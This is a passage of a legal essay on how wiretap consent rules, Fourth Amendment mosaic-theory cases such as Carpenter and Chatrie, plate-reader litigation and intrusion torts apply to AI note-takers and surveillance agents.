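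Oregon lets one participant record a telephone call, but anyone who records a conversation in person must generally tell the others, though they don't have to agree. Project Veritas, an organisation known for undercover recordings, argued that this rule violated its freedom of speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2023, but a larger panel upheld the rule in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2025). The majority thought the rule didn't restrict speech based on its content and that Oregon had a significant interest in protecting conversations from unannounced recording. Journalists could still record openly, interview people and report what they had heard. The dissenters thought the rule was far too broad because it covers conversations in public places where nobody expects privacy.

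The right to record is strongest against the police. In 2007 Simon Glik used his phone to film officers arresting a young man on Boston Common, and the officers arrested him under the Massachusetts wiretap statute, which forbids secret recording. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), the First Circuit held that the First Amendment clearly protected him and that the officers lacked probable cause because he had recorded openly. In 2020 the same court extended this protection to secret recordings of police officers working in public. These decisions rest on the public's interest in what officials do, so they don't help someone who wants to record colleagues discussing a budget.

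The strong form of the inheritance claim therefore produces different results in different states. In New York the user may record a meeting and might pass that permission on to an agent. California bars the user from secretly recording a confidential meeting, so the agent has no permission to inherit for that.

### Whose ear is it?

A second California rule, section 631, has become the main one in disputes about AI. It forbids outsiders to tap a line or learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping* describes a 2025 case in which the court confirmed that the rule does not apply to the parties themselves. The provider of an AI note-taker can therefore be liable under section 631 only if it counts as an outsider rather than as part of a participant.

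In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a California court held that a man who taped his own telephone call and later played the tape to other people had not violated section 631, because each party to a call knows the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone else listen in on a call with her former husband, and the California Supreme Court held that this could violate the section. The court distinguished repeating a conversation later from letting in an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine, much as Harlan had distinguished the tattler from the third ear.

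*Ribas* poses a problem for the view that agents inherit the permissions of the people they act for. The woman was free to listen to the call and describe it afterwards, but her freedom to listen did not pass to the person she had asked to help.

Courts have since had to decide whether software resembles the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the second listener in *Ribas*. The first test is what the provider does with the data. Midpage's *Graham v. Noom, Inc* summarizes a 2021 case in which users of the weight-loss website Noom sued over a tool made by the company FullStory. The tool recorded their typing, clicks and scrolling so that Noom could replay each visit. A federal court dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because the users had not alleged that FullStory used the recordings for itself. The court treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because it had only supplied the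 tool and stored the recordings.

The second test depends on what the provider is *able* to do with the data. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called several companies' customer service lines sued Google over an AI product that transcribed their calls in real time and suggested replies to the staff. Google compared the product to a tape recorder, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because Google's terms said it could use the data to improve its models if the business customer allowed it. National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) reports that Google also pointed to contracts forbidding such use, but the judge held that these did not remove its ability to use the data. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), Google also argued that the software had done the listening and was not a "person". The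 judge answered that Google was a person and had acted through its technology.

*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains the reasoning behind the second test. Eliza Taylor had phoned Domino's to order a pizza and given her address and card number to an AI assistant run by another company, ConverseNow. Section 631 has a separate clause against *using* what an eavesdropper learns, which would add nothing if people counted as eavesdroppers only once they used the information. The court in *Ribas* also had not considered what the second listener meant to do with the conversation. The judge adopted the capability test, although Taylor had also alleged actual use and might have won at this stage under *Graham* too.

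The argument from the statute's wording is good, and the capability test also suits the other people in a meeting, who can't inspect a provider's servers or know when its terms will change. The test's weakness is that almost any company that processes audio on its own computers could use the audio for something else, and a provider gets no credit for keeping a promise not to. The same choice between conduct and capability comes up in other fields.

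Other rulings have required plaintiffs to show more than a company's ability to access their communications. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a Ninth Circuit decision from July 2025, *Gutierrez v. Converse*, in which the customer lost. The evidence showed at most that a vendor could read customers' chat messages, not that it had read any in transit. Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), as the litigator Vivian Wen recounts, users complained that Google had turned on its Gemini AI features in their email, chat and video meetings by default. They could not say what Gemini had accessed, and the judge held that they had no standing to sue.

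### The Otter.ai litigation

Otter.ai makes a note-taker that joins video meetings as a visible participant. A Californian named Brewer sued the company in August 2025 (*Brewer v. Otter.ai*), and the court later combined the suit with similar ones. According to Michigan Public (2025), the central allegation is that the software typically asks the host for permission to record but does not by default ask anyone else. If the host has linked a calendar or meeting account to Otter, the note-taker may allegedly join without anyone's express consent. The plaintiffs say it recorded job interviews and medical consultations, sometimes after participants had tried to switch it off, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026). Otter says it removes identifying details before it uses audio to improve its speech recognition.

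In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main claims go ahead under the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy act and an Illinois law on biometric data. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found that recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent was a plausible injury. The plaintiffs in *Thele* had been unable to show one. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but let the plaintiffs amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. To show that a conversation was confidential, they had to give some detail about its substance, not just call it private or sensitive.

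Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge decided only that the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. She did so because the complaint said that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models and services. Clifford Chance overstates the ruling by describing her as holding that Otter *was* an eavesdropper. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true. The allegations include actual use, which would satisfy either test, so the case may never settle which test is right.

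The federal claim faces a separate obstacle, because one participant's consent is normally enough to make a recording lawful. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that the plaintiffs rely on the exception for recordings made for a criminal or tortious purpose.

Courts have ruled both ways on similar products (Holland & Knight, 2026). In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a California judge let a claim against a call-analysis company proceed in November 2025. The judge in a case against Heartland and the telephone company RingCentral dismissed the claim under a federal exception for equipment used in the ordinary course of business.

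A suit filed in July 2026 against Granola, another note-taking company, raises the question of notice more sharply because Granola's software captures audio directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears on the screen. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* notes that a win for Otter would not necessarily lead to a win for Granola, because a court could distinguish a visible note-taker from a hidden one.

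### The agent at the meeting

Suppose a user brings an AI agent to take notes at a colleague's video meeting in California, and nobody else has agreed to it. Whether the agent's provider counts as an eavesdropper under section 631 depends on how the agent handles the audio and which test the judge adopts.

| How the agent handles the audio | Test of what the provider does (*Graham*) | Test of what the provider is able to do (*Ambriz*) |
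|---|---|---|
| It transcribes on the user's laptop and sends the provider nothing | Extension of the user | Extension of the user |
| The provider's servers transcribe, and a contract forbids any other use | Extension of the user | Probably an eavesdropper |
| The provider's servers transcribe, and the provider trains models on the transcripts | Eavesdropper | Eavesdropper |

The tests differ only on the contract. A provider in that position could try to make other uses technically impossible, for example by processing the audio in a form its own staff and systems can't read. In one of the decisions that *Taylor* follows, the court noted the lack of evidence that the software was *incapable* of serving another purpose, which suggests such evidence might help.

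Even an agent that runs entirely on the laptop has to satisfy section 632. If the meeting is confidential, the user needs everyone's consent to record it, with or without AI. A visible note-taker helps because people who can see it have reason to expect a recording. It is less clear whether they consent by staying, particularly if their manager is the host.

In New York the user's own consent would normally be enough, and the provider's status would matter much less. At an in-person meeting in Oregon the user would have to tell the others.

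The answer changes again if the user sends the agent alone. The user is then not taking part, so in a one-party state, someone who is, perhaps the host who admits the agent, would have to consent. In the nearest ruling, *Taylor*, ConverseNow argued that it was itself a party to the calls because customers never reached Domino's. The judge rejected this because the customers believed they were talking to Domino's. The argument that an agent is a party would be stronger if the agent announced what it is and whom it represents.

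An agent can also keep listening after its user has left. Marathon Engineering dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, in a remote meeting in February 2025. After she left the call, her colleagues kept talking and a note-taker called Fireflies.ai kept transcribing. According to Clifford Chance, it later gave her a transcript in which one of them hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man", and she sued for discrimination in August 2026. Her case isn't about wiretapping, but it shows how the argument from risk can fail. People take the risk that a listener will remember what they say, but they don't usually expect someone who has left to go on listening. An agent that stays after its user leaves is no longer helping a participant to remember.

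Designers could restore some of what Harlan wanted to protect. An agent might write a page of notes during the meeting, keep the decisions and delete the audio and transcript within the hour, leaving the user with roughly what a careful colleague would have. This would do little to protect the provider under section 631, which covers learning the contents of a conversation as well as keeping them. Under *Ambriz*, a provider that could have kept the audio for its own purposes might still count as an eavesdropper.

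## When do many lawful observations add up to an unlawful one?

A police officer may follow a car for an afternoon without a warrant, and so may the officer on the next shift. If the department keeps this up for a month, it learns far more about the driver than any one officer saw. Under the mosaic theory, observations that are individually lawful can together amount to a search. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* compares each observation to a tile, which reveals little until someone sees the whole picture.

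### From a beeper to a month of GPS

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota police hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform that they thought a suspect would use to make drugs. They followed the car carrying it into Wisconsin, partly by sight and partly by signal. They lost both the car and the signal, then picked up the signal again about an hour later near a cabin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone who drives on public roads reveals the route to anyone who looks, and the officers learned nothing from the beeper that they could not have learned by keeping the car in view. The defendant objected that the police could then watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that if such "dragnet-type" practices ever arose, it could decide then whether different principles applied.

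A year later, in *Karo*, the Court did find a search, because that beeper was inside a house. The two decisions distinguished the road from the home, but neither dealt with how long the police may watch.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, took up that question in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). The police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine, and tracked his Jeep by GPS day and night for 28 days. Their warrant had expired by the time they attached the device. Judge Douglas Ginsburg read *Knotts* as a ruling about a single journey. He reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but the chance that anybody would see all of them was practically nil, so Jones had not exposed the whole month's movements to the public. Ginsburg added that the month of trips revealed more than the same trips viewed separately. An observer learns little about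 a woman from one visit to a gynaecologist, but could infer more if she goes to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later. Ginsburg took the word "mosaic" from the government's lawyers, who often argue in secrecy cases that harmless-looking documents can reveal a secret when combined.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court agreed that there had been a search, but Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on property. The police had physically attached a device to the Jeep to gather information. That reasoning doesn't cover an observer who touches nothing, such as an AI agent reading camera feeds. However, five justices wrote or joined concurring opinions about privacy. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought people could reasonably expect the police not to record a car's every movement for a long period, at least for most crimes. He didn't say when tracking becomes a search,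 only that it had done so in this case before the end of four weeks. Justice Sotomayor, who also joined Scalia's opinion, worried about short periods too, because a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private.

### What it costs to follow someone

Alito also explained why the question had seldom come up before. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for weeks took a large team, so the police did it only in important cases. Scalia had suggested that an eighteenth-century constable might have hidden in a suspect's coach, but Alito doubted that a constable would have fit.

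Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani borrowed the joke for the title of *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), which estimates the hourly cost of each tracking method. A covert tail with five cars cost about $275 an hour, and following a beeper cost a little over $100. A GPS device used for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. The cost of tracking a phone depended on the carrier's fee, and was about four cents an hour at the cheapest monthly rate they found.

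At these rates, 28 days (672 hours) of tracking would cost about $185,000 with the five-car team, $240 with the GPS device and $30 with phone records. For the price of tailing one suspect for four weeks, a police department could track more than 700 cars by GPS or about 6,000 phones. *Knotts* would not have barred the department from tailing an innocent person with five cars, but the expense prevented it. Cheaper tracking removed that limit without a vote by any legislature.

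Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the older one did. The beeper was only about two and a half times cheaper than following a suspect with cars, whereas GPS was about 300 times cheaper than the beeper, so the rule fits both *Knotts* and *Jones*. But a threshold that fits two cases is easy to find, and a price ratio doesn't show whether the saving enables abuse or something welcome, such as finding a stolen car in seconds.

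The estimates also predate AI agents. GPS removed the cost of the drivers, but somebody still had to interpret the data, and street cameras produced far more footage than anyone could watch. An agent that can watch the footage removes most of the remaining cost.

### Phones and the records that companies keep

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, although they may search the person's pockets without one. The government argued that searching a phone was no different from searching a wallet. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this was like saying a ride on horseback was no different from a flight to the moon. A typical phone of the time could hold millions of pages of text or thousands of pictures, going back years, and its different kinds of records revealed more in combination than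 any one alone. Because the Court based the warrant requirement on how much a phone could hold, the requirement applies even if an officer opens only a few files.

Companies hold even larger collections, and for decades the police could often get them without a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to cheques and deposit slips held by a bank in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The Court reasoned that the customers had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on, much as White took the risk that his companion was an informer.

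*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that doctrine. Police who suspected Carpenter of a string of robberies ordered a carrier, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites his phone had connected to. The records logged his location an average of 101 times a day, to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that this was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements.

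Roberts gave reasons that went beyond *Jones*. People leave their cars but carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices. Police must choose a suspect before they use a GPS device, but phone companies keep records on everyone, so officers can choose a person later and trace their past movements. Roberts rejected the government's third-party doctrine argument because the records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers and because people don't really choose to share them when they need a phone to take part in modern life. The Court left open whether the police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

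### Two hours of location data

The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Witnesses and security cameras showed that he had approached from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police learned nothing more.

The police obtained a geofence warrant, which directs a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. Google's Location History service recorded where a user's phone was about every two minutes, or 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been in the circle during the hour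 around the robbery. The officers picked nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had gone over two hours, inside and outside the circle. The officers then picked three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after it.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected any such grace period. She wrote that even a short record can show a visit to an abortion clinic or a political rally. More fundamentally, she wrote, whether the police have searched doesn't depend on how much information they get. In *Katz* they had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house.

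Kagan's next argument matters most for AI agents. The police took only two hours of data, but they could choose those hours with hindsight from a database of everywhere that hundreds of millions of people had been. She thought this made the short extract "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit" on its power. She therefore measured the intrusion by what the police could look up, much as the judge in *Ambriz* asked what Google *could* do with customers' calls.

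She distinguished *Knotts* because that case involved a rudimentary beeper and a journey on public roads, whereas people carry phones indoors. The officers had seen data on some users' trips to homes, a school and a hospital. The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan replied that officers can't know in advance what they will find, so whether the surveillance is a search has to be settled from the start.

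The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, since Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged people to turn it on, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, and people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with their phones. She compared the location records to emails, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The notes an AI agent keeps for its user on a provider's servers look similar, so the police would probably need a warrant to get them. That requirement protects the user, but it doesn't obviously protect a neighbour whom the agent has been watching.

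### Gorsuch, Alito and Barrett

Four justices joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result, which made the vote six to three. He asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long. That is close to the strong form of the inheritance claim, that a machine may do whatever the officer may do. Kagan's answer has to be that an officer tailing someone starts with a suspect and keeps no record of everyone else, while Google's database already contained the past movements of anyone the police might later suspect.

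Gorsuch preferred to ask who owned the data instead of relying on expectations of privacy. The Fourth Amendment protects "papers" and "effects", and he took "effects" to include personal property of almost any kind. Google's agreement described the location data as the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie still owned the data while Google stored it, just as drivers still own their cars after handing the keys to a valet. This theory is easier to apply than the majority's when people keep their own records with a company. But it gives little help to someone who appears in somebody else's records, such as a driver photographed by a city's cameras.

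Alito, dissenting, thought the majority had discarded the limits that made *Carpenter* tolerable. The police had asked for two hours of data centred on a public place, from a service Chatrie had chosen to turn on. Alito predicted that the new rule would spread beyond location data. People can hardly live without bank cards either, and bank records can show which clinics, churches and bars someone visits, yet the police can still obtain them without a warrant under *Miller*. He asked whether the rule would cover search histories, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments next. He noted that companies such as Google increasingly combine a customer's data from several services, which will make it harder to give each kind of record its own rule.

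Alito makes a good point about bank records, and the majority did not give a convincing reason for treating them so differently. But his position on duration has a problem. Kagan quoted his own opinion in *Jones* on how rarely the police could once afford to follow people, and retrieving two hours of data from a database costs even less.

Alito also objected that the case was nearly pointless, because Google had begun storing Location History on users' own devices in July 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not object to *Carpenter* or to hearing the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

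The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the warrant let the officers choose whom to investigate further. They had initially asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have argued that the warrant was too broad. By late October the appeals court had scheduled argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that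 the courts will still let the evidence against Chatrie stand because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

### Kerr's questions

The best-known critique of this line of thought is law professor Orin Kerr's *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Judges had traditionally asked whether each police action was a search. Under the mosaic theory, they must decide whether the actions taken together amount to one, and Kerr argued that nobody had explained how to do that.

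Courts would have to decide when tracking becomes a search. If 28 days of it is a search and one trip isn't, an officer needs to know on which day to get a warrant. Courts would also have to decide whether to count only GPS data or add photographs, phone records and hours of watching from a parked car, and whether the search happens when the police collect the information or when they analyse it. They would need a rule for combining separate periods of surveillance, because the police might track someone for three days, stop for a week and start again, or two agencies might each watch for a short time without knowing about the other. Kerr also doubted that judges could work out what a warrant for a mosaic should say, or which evidence to exclude if the police never got one. He recommended that courts drop the theory.

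Kagan used very similar questions against the government. If the police had a six-hour grace period, she asked in a footnote, could they request data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 p.m.? Would a state investigation and a federal one get six hours each? She avoided these problems by treating the first request as a search. For phone location data, that settles when the search starts, and there is no need to group requests because each one is already a search.

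Stevens & Lee suggests that *Chatrie* may end the mosaic theory in practice. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* reads the decision as a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removed its time limit. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the ruling surprising and expansive, and said it may give people more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

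The mosaic theory seems unnecessary when one company already holds the complete record. But Kagan's solution works only if even the smallest extract can be a search, and a glance at a street plainly isn't one. If the police combine many such glances, a court can find a search only by considering them together, and then it has to answer all of Kerr's questions. The Court also stressed that Google's Location History was precise, covered everyone, reached into the past and followed people indoors, but it did not say whether another database must have all four features to be treated the same way.

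### Planes and pole cameras

Lower courts have faced these questions in cases about cameras. In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes over the city in daylight and photograph about 90 per cent of it once a second. Each person appeared as a dot about a pixel wide. After a crime, analysts could trace the dots at the scene backwards and forwards in time, and check them against street cameras and licence-plate readers. The company kept the images for 45 days.

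The city argued that its tracking was short-term because it could follow an anonymous dot only until dark. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held 8–7 that using the data was a search. People usually start and end the day at home, so the police could work out whom a dot represented and connect that person's movements over several days. Although the images were much less detailed than those in *Dow Chemical* and the planes flew where anyone might fly, the court was concerned with what the city could reconstruct from the images.

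Pole cameras raise the opposite problem, because they record one place for a long time. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), police had used three cameras to film the outside of a house in Illinois for about 18 months. The Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search because the cameras recorded only what a passer-by could have seen, though it expressed unease about where such surveillance might lead. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the full First Circuit split three to three on whether eight months of filming was a search, but all six judges let the prosecution use the evidence.

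Some state courts have been stricter. The supreme courts of Colorado and South Dakota held that filming a home for months without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, because it reveals the routines of residents and their guests (Reason, 2025).

*Chatrie* doesn't clearly help the homeowner in these cases. If quantity never matters, the police can argue that watching a front door for 18 months is no more a search than watching it for the first minute was. The homeowner could reply that after a year, the camera's recording is a database from which the police can select any afternoon. The homeowner's argument is closer to Kagan's reasoning, but courts would still have to decide how large a recording must be for that argument to apply.

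### Licence-plate readers

The most active litigation concerns cameras that photograph passing cars and store the plate number, time and place. The largest supplier, Flock Safety, lets police forces search one another's records. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, who live in the Norfolk area of Virginia, sued the city of Norfolk over its camera network. According to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents them, a federal judge let the case go ahead in 2025, finding that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy.

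The city won in the same court on 27 January 2026. The judge reasoned that the cameras do not capture all of a person's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026) reports that there are 176 cameras and that the judge warned they could violate people's rights in the future. The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case. The appeals judges will have guidance from *Chatrie* that the trial judge lacked, as WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out. The appeal was still pending in October.

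A federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite conclusion on 1 October 2026 in *United States v. Kyle*. A deputy sheriff in Tulsa County had looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's national database and received a month of sightings from several states. He then stopped and searched the car and found methamphetamine. In Hill's view, the deputy had no apparent reason for the lookup except the car's California plate. His stated reasons were "traffic violation" and "investigation", according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026). Hill excluded the evidence. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, quotes her objection that the police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts" and use the information whenever convenient.

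Late in November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. He held that Flock's license plate readers show only a car on a public road at a particular moment, and that a court may not speculate about what Flock's system might become (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

The amount of data doesn't explain these results. The Norfolk figure below, 526 sightings of Schmidt's car between mid-February and early July 2025, comes from the plaintiffs' filings.

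| Case | Period of the records | Average location points a day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (phone company) | 7 days | 101 | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (Google) | 2 hours | About 720 | Yes |
| Norfolk (city plate readers) | About 4½ months | About 4 | No, under appeal |
| *Kyle* (national plate database) | 1 month | About 2 | Yes |

Kyle won even though he had the sparsest record. Hill considered the whole system, which collects information on every passing car for officers to retrieve later, while Lewis considered the individual photographs. Hill's approach is closer to *Chatrie*, where the majority refused to judge the extract apart from the database. But Lewis could rely on *Knotts*, which Kagan had distinguished partly because the car in that case stayed on public roads, as the cars in these cases did. Hill answered that phones also move through public places, but that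 doesn't fully address Kagan's concern that phones go into private places as well.

Commentators disagree about the trend. Reason said courts had almost uniformly rejected such challenges, and noted that a California judge dismissed one brought against San Jose under the state's constitution the day after *Kyle*. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, considers the recent rulings a sign that warrantless use is unconstitutional. Hill's decision does not bind other courts, and Lewis's ruling came two weeks after Tokson wrote. Cities may act sooner than the courts, since Tokson also reports that more than 80 have cancelled their plate-reader contracts or let them lapse.

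### An officer's agent with many feeds

Suppose a detective is allowed to watch any of a city's 400 street cameras, look up license plates and read a public website of court hearings. The detective asks an AI agent where a woman has been since Monday. The agent recognizes her coat on one camera and her car on another, finds footage of her outside a courthouse and a clinic, and replies with a timeline of her week.

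The argument for letting the agent do this is that the detective could lawfully have looked at every item. The agent only drew conclusions from them, and drawing conclusions is not by itself a search under *Kyllo*. A court that examined each step separately, as Kerr recommends, would probably agree. Gorsuch's property theory wouldn't help the woman either, because the footage belongs to the city.

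The opposing argument starts from *Maynard*. The detective was free to watch one or a few cameras at a time, and no detective could have watched 400 of them for a week. Permission to see any one piece of footage doesn't obviously include permission to assemble all of it. The Baltimore decision supports this, since the court focused on what analysts could reconstruct from the images rather than how little each image showed.

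It probably matters whether the agent works live or from recordings. An agent that follows one suspect from camera to camera resembles the tail in *Knotts*, even though it costs almost nothing. If the agent can search last month's footage for anybody the detective names, the city has something much closer to Google's database, even if it never meant to build one. The recordings may sit in ten separate systems, each too limited to show the whole of anyone's movements, but that separation protects nobody once an agent can answer questions across all ten. Civil liberties groups have raised an early form of this problem in the Norfolk appeal. ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes how plate readers feed location points into sprawling, interconnected databases, and EPIC (2026) argues that the police combine them with other data to infer who people are. Even a judge who, like Lewis, considers only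 the facts as they are would have to take the agent into account.

If a court treated the joined feeds as one database, the detective could not defend the search by pointing to how little the agent reported. An agent might search a month of footage of the whole city and return a single address. That is far less than the two hours of location data in *Chatrie*, but under Kagan's reasoning the amount returned would not matter.

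A warrant would then raise Jackson's problem in a new form. The *Chatrie* warrant required officers only to "attempt to narrow down the list", and they did so only under pressure from Google. If an agent were connected directly to the city's cameras, no outside company would be involved to object, so the judge would need to specify in the warrant whom the agent may trace and how it may choose among them.

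## Do limits written for the police apply to private people and their agents?

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a husband who asked an AI agent to trace his wife's movements over a week would not need a warrant. Kairys and Shapiro, in *Private Intelligence Abuses*, describe how hard it is to get around the amendment's limit to government action. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), a customer argued that a power company had to follow constitutional procedures before cutting off her electricity. The state had given the company a monopoly over an essential service, but the Supreme Court still treated it as a private business. A company that sells AI agents is even less like a branch of government than the utility was.

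Judges and legislators could still use the reasoning from the police cases when they decide what private people may do. One reason to hesitate is that the police, unlike a nosy neighbour, can arrest people, force their way into homes and use what they see to put someone in prison.

Private observers also have free-speech interests that police officers on duty lack. A tenant may want to photograph a landlord's neglected repairs, or a reporter may want to use public records to find out who owns a row of empty houses. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated creating and sharing information as speech. A law against combining public facts would probably face a similar free-speech challenge.

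The warrant requirement also makes it hard to extend limits on the police to private people. When a court calls something a search, the police can usually still do it if they persuade a judge first. Private people cannot get a warrant, so the same rule, applied to them unchanged, would be an outright ban.

### Why private observation still matters

A person who is watched loses much the same privacy whoever is watching. In Judge Ginsburg's example in *Maynard*, a woman's trips suggest that she is pregnant. She may mind her employer or a former partner finding out more than she minds the police finding out.

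The government can also obtain what private people gather. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company had taken papers from the office of an executive it had dismissed, and the Supreme Court let prosecutors use them because the government had played no part in taking them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express staff opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Court held that a federal agent didn't need a warrant to look again at what the staff had already found. The government can buy information too. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it bought commercial phone-location data and did not think it needed a warrant. *Chatrie* may protect an AI agent's notes when the police demand them from its provider, but it wouldn't stop the user from handing them over.

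The police cases also depend on what private people do. Routine public flights weakened the homeowner's privacy claim in *Ciraolo*, and general public use of a device could weaken a similar claim under *Kyllo*. If private people are allowed to use AI agents to watch their neighbours, the police can argue that they are only doing what everyone else does.

On balance, the police cases are more useful for explaining what people lose when they are watched than for the rules they set. Arguments about the power to imprison have little relevance to a neighbour, but arguments about what a month of observations reveals apply to police and neighbours alike. Private law can then set its own conditions, and in a few places it set similar limits before the police cases did.

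### Following Ralph Nader

Most American states let people sue for intrusion upon seclusion, usually defined as intentionally intruding, physically or otherwise, on another person's solitude or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone published anything. H2O's *Nader v. General Motors Corporation*, a casebook chapter, explains that the problem lies partly in how the defendant got the information.

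Ralph Nader, a critic of car safety, alleged that General Motors tried to intimidate him into silence when he was about to publish *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He accused its agents of questioning his acquaintances about his politics and sex life, sending women to proposition him, making threatening calls, tapping his telephone and following him in public. In *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals had to assume these allegations were true and decide which could count as an invasion of privacy. It applied the law of Washington, DC, where most of the events took place.

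Chief Judge Stanley Fuld held that the information had to be confidential and the conduct unreasonably intrusive. The wiretapping clearly qualified, but the interviews did not, because Nader had taken the risk that people he confided in would talk. The threatening calls and the women did not qualify either, since neither was a way of gathering private information, although Nader could still rely on them in a separate claim for emotional distress.

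Fuld found the surveillance harder to classify. Merely watching someone in a public place is not an invasion of privacy, he wrote, but surveillance can be so "overzealous" that the victim can sue. Nader said one agent had followed him into a bank and got close enough to see the denominations of the bills he was withdrawing. Fuld thought nobody had the right to try to find out how much money Nader was taking out just because he was in a bank, unless he let "any casual observer" see it. No jury decided whether the agent had gone too far. According to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, the company settled for $425,000 and apologized publicly.

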